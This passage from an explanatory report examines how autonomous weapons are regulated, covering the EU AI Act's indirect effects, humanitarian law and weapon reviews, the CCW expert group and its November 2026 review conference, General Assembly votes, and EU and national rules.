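The Act can also affect military AI indirectly, through the companies that make it. Vogiatzoglou argues in the Verfassungsblog article that companies supplying both public-security customers, such as the police, and national-security ones will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act does not strictly require this, because a company can sell a compliant version to everyone. A second version makes sense only if military or security customers want something the Act would not allow, or if compliance makes the product too slow or expensive for them. Vogiatzoglou expects that a separate product for national security may often be unprofitable, in which case armies and intelligence services would buy systems built to civilian rules.

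Cheverton (2025) makes a broader version of this argument in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She calls the boundaries of military exclusions "porous" because military and civilian systems use the same technology. Rules for general-purpose AI can change which models are available to armed forces, and restrictions on police AI can shrink the market for surveillance tools and so raise their price for defence customers. Court rulings on civilian law could also affect an army's liability outside combat.

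Cheverton's paper, written for the defence community and sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, mostly identifies possible effects without measuring them. She does not consider all of them harmful. She advises armed forces to adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where they can, since this would save money and help in areas such as aviation, where military and civilian systems may share airspace.

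## Where are rules on autonomous weapons being made?

States make the rules on autonomous weapons mostly through international law, in treaties on warfare and in talks at the United Nations. The law of war already applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. In November 2026 the states meeting in Geneva gave a group of experts until 2028 to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

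### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes this law, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A weapon that keeps learning after activation may be illegal because its users may be unable to predict what it will attack.

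If a weapon passes that test, an army must still use it lawfully. Suppose an army launches a drone that will search an area for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. The principle of distinction allows the army to attack only military targets, so it needs good grounds to expect that the drone will not mistake a tractor for a tank. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander has to judge this before launch, without knowing which vehicle the drone will hit or who will be standing beside it. The rule on precautions requires the army to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including checking targets and calling off an attack if circumstances change. The army may therefore have to shorten the flight, shrink the search area or keep an operator who can stop the drone.

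The ICRC concludes that commanders must ensure that every strike an autonomous weapon could carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. This is easier for some targets than for others. A warship is always a military target, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. People are harder still, because a soldier becomes protected the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and with a human supervisor, but that these limits are loosening.

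States also have to examine new weapons before they use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Council of Delegates (2023), a meeting of Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, called this duty "rigorous legal review" in the draft elements of a resolution. For the drone, reviewers would need to know how often its software misidentifies vehicles in fog or in a town. They would probably have to repeat the review if an update changed how the drone selects targets.

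The weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons. The state does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks the review. All EU member states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

### The expert group in Geneva

Talks on more specific rules take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States add protocols for particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a new treaty often cite the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had used them. The most recent protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after fighting.

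States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Its 2023 mandate required it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the components of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether that agreement would be a treaty (reproduced in United Nations, 2025).

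Much of the work followed a two-part approach of prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restricting the others. The summer 2026 draft did both. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and adequately predictable target selection. The ICRC thought this a sufficient basis for negotiations, but also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Earlier drafts had included the limit to such targets.

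The group instead weakened the text before adopting its report on 4 September. Any state could still reopen the drafts because, under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) from the previous December, agreement was provisional until the whole text had consensus. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, still called the result "monumental" because every party had accepted it.

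*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the final elements. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles, and that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been dropped despite wide support.

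### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what the experts should do next. It ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) states that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

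The table compares the adopted mandate with the main proposals, as 日本時事新聞 took them from the conference documents.

| Text | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US proposal | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
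| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Under the adopted mandate, the experts must agree by consensus on a draft instrument that specifies how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether that law needs further development. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts meet next on 1–5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September.

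The wording became weaker over the final two days, according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still gave the experts a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

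Russia had also held up the conference from the first day. According to the news aggregator Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), Russia objected to letting observers such as the EU and civil-society groups speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they formally endorsed the September elements, which gives the experts an agreed text to work from.

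The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, because the experts now have to write an instrument and not just its elements. But a state that opposes a treaty can block one in the expert group and again when the parties meet in 2028.

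### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to AI weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for extra restrictions. Russia accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding text would be better because states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changes. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Israel also opposed treaty negotiations, according to Reuters.

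The positions of some European governments are less clear. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the Guardian counted France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. After the conference, the Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Reuters reported that Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave the legal form open, which would explain why newspapers put France and Germany on both sides.

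A large majority nevertheless favours binding rules. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Swiss broadcaster swissinfo also reported nearly 100 countries, though it may have relied on the same count. Other totals differ because they measure different things. Before the conference, the ICRC counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations, while the campaign had claimed in August that more than 120 had indicated support for a treaty. The figure of 98 is a plausible count of governments that support a binding instrument in principle, but it is the campaign's own figure, and those states would not necessarily all ratify one.

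Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but they object that it leaves too much to each state's judgement. Austria warned of many different national interpretations, and the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Under existing law, a government may field an autonomous drone if it concludes in its own review that the drone can tell a fighter from a civilian. If autonomous weapons that target people were banned, the government could no longer rely on that review to justify using the drone against people.

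The American argument for flexibility is reasonable for technical standards, which age quickly, but weaker against a ban on targeting people, which would not depend on how a particular generation of software works. The claim that autonomy can protect civilians could be true of a particular weapon in a particular setting, but it is no guide to which weapons are safe enough. A treaty, however, would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.

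### The General Assembly and the case for leaving Geneva

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, approved a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 reported the result as 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. This was a committee vote, though some reports describe it as a vote of the General Assembly itself. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December.

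Neither vote creates law on weapons. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations to states, and its binding decisions are mostly about the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. A resolution can still show how isolated the opponents are. The Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

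Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Groups of willing states also went outside the CCW to negotiate the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, after unsatisfactory talks in Geneva. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

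Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Japan argued in 2024 that rules will be effective only if the countries with advanced technology take part. This is the best reason to keep negotiating in the CCW, and the bans on mines and cluster munitions support it, since China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have also decided to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. But consensus in the CCW does not guarantee participation either, since a state can let a protocol pass and then not join it. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could at least set rules for its members and might put pressure on other states, whereas the CCW may produce no binding rules at all.

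### What the EU does outside the AI Act

The EU cannot vote in Geneva, and its member states disagree, but it has some influence through its budget. Article 10(6) of Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which governs the European Defence Fund, rules out support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. The article still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

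This funding condition is the closest EU law comes to a rule on lethal autonomous weapons. A member state or company can still develop such a weapon with its own money. The condition covers only strikes against humans, so it does not rule out funding for a system that attacks radars without human control. The treaty limits on EU defence law matter less here because the Union is deciding how to spend its own budget rather than telling armies what they may own.

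The European Parliament has gone further, but only in non-binding resolutions. On 12 September 2018, it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to call for international negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It also urged the member states to adopt a common position. It called for a ban again in a January 2021 resolution on AI and international law, and in later resolutions on defence policy.

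### National rules and political promises

Some governments have set rules for their own forces. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without other countries' agreement.

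In 2023, the United States also launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It includes promises to review the legality of weapons and to test them, but it is not binding. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar documents. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, but China and the United States did not.

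During the week of the Geneva conference, the two countries' presidents discussed military AI in separate talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, so it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each strike or only switching the weapon on. In Geneva, the United States continued to resist a binding treaty.

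The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join it. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence, so the convention, like the AI Act, does not regulate autonomous weapons in war.
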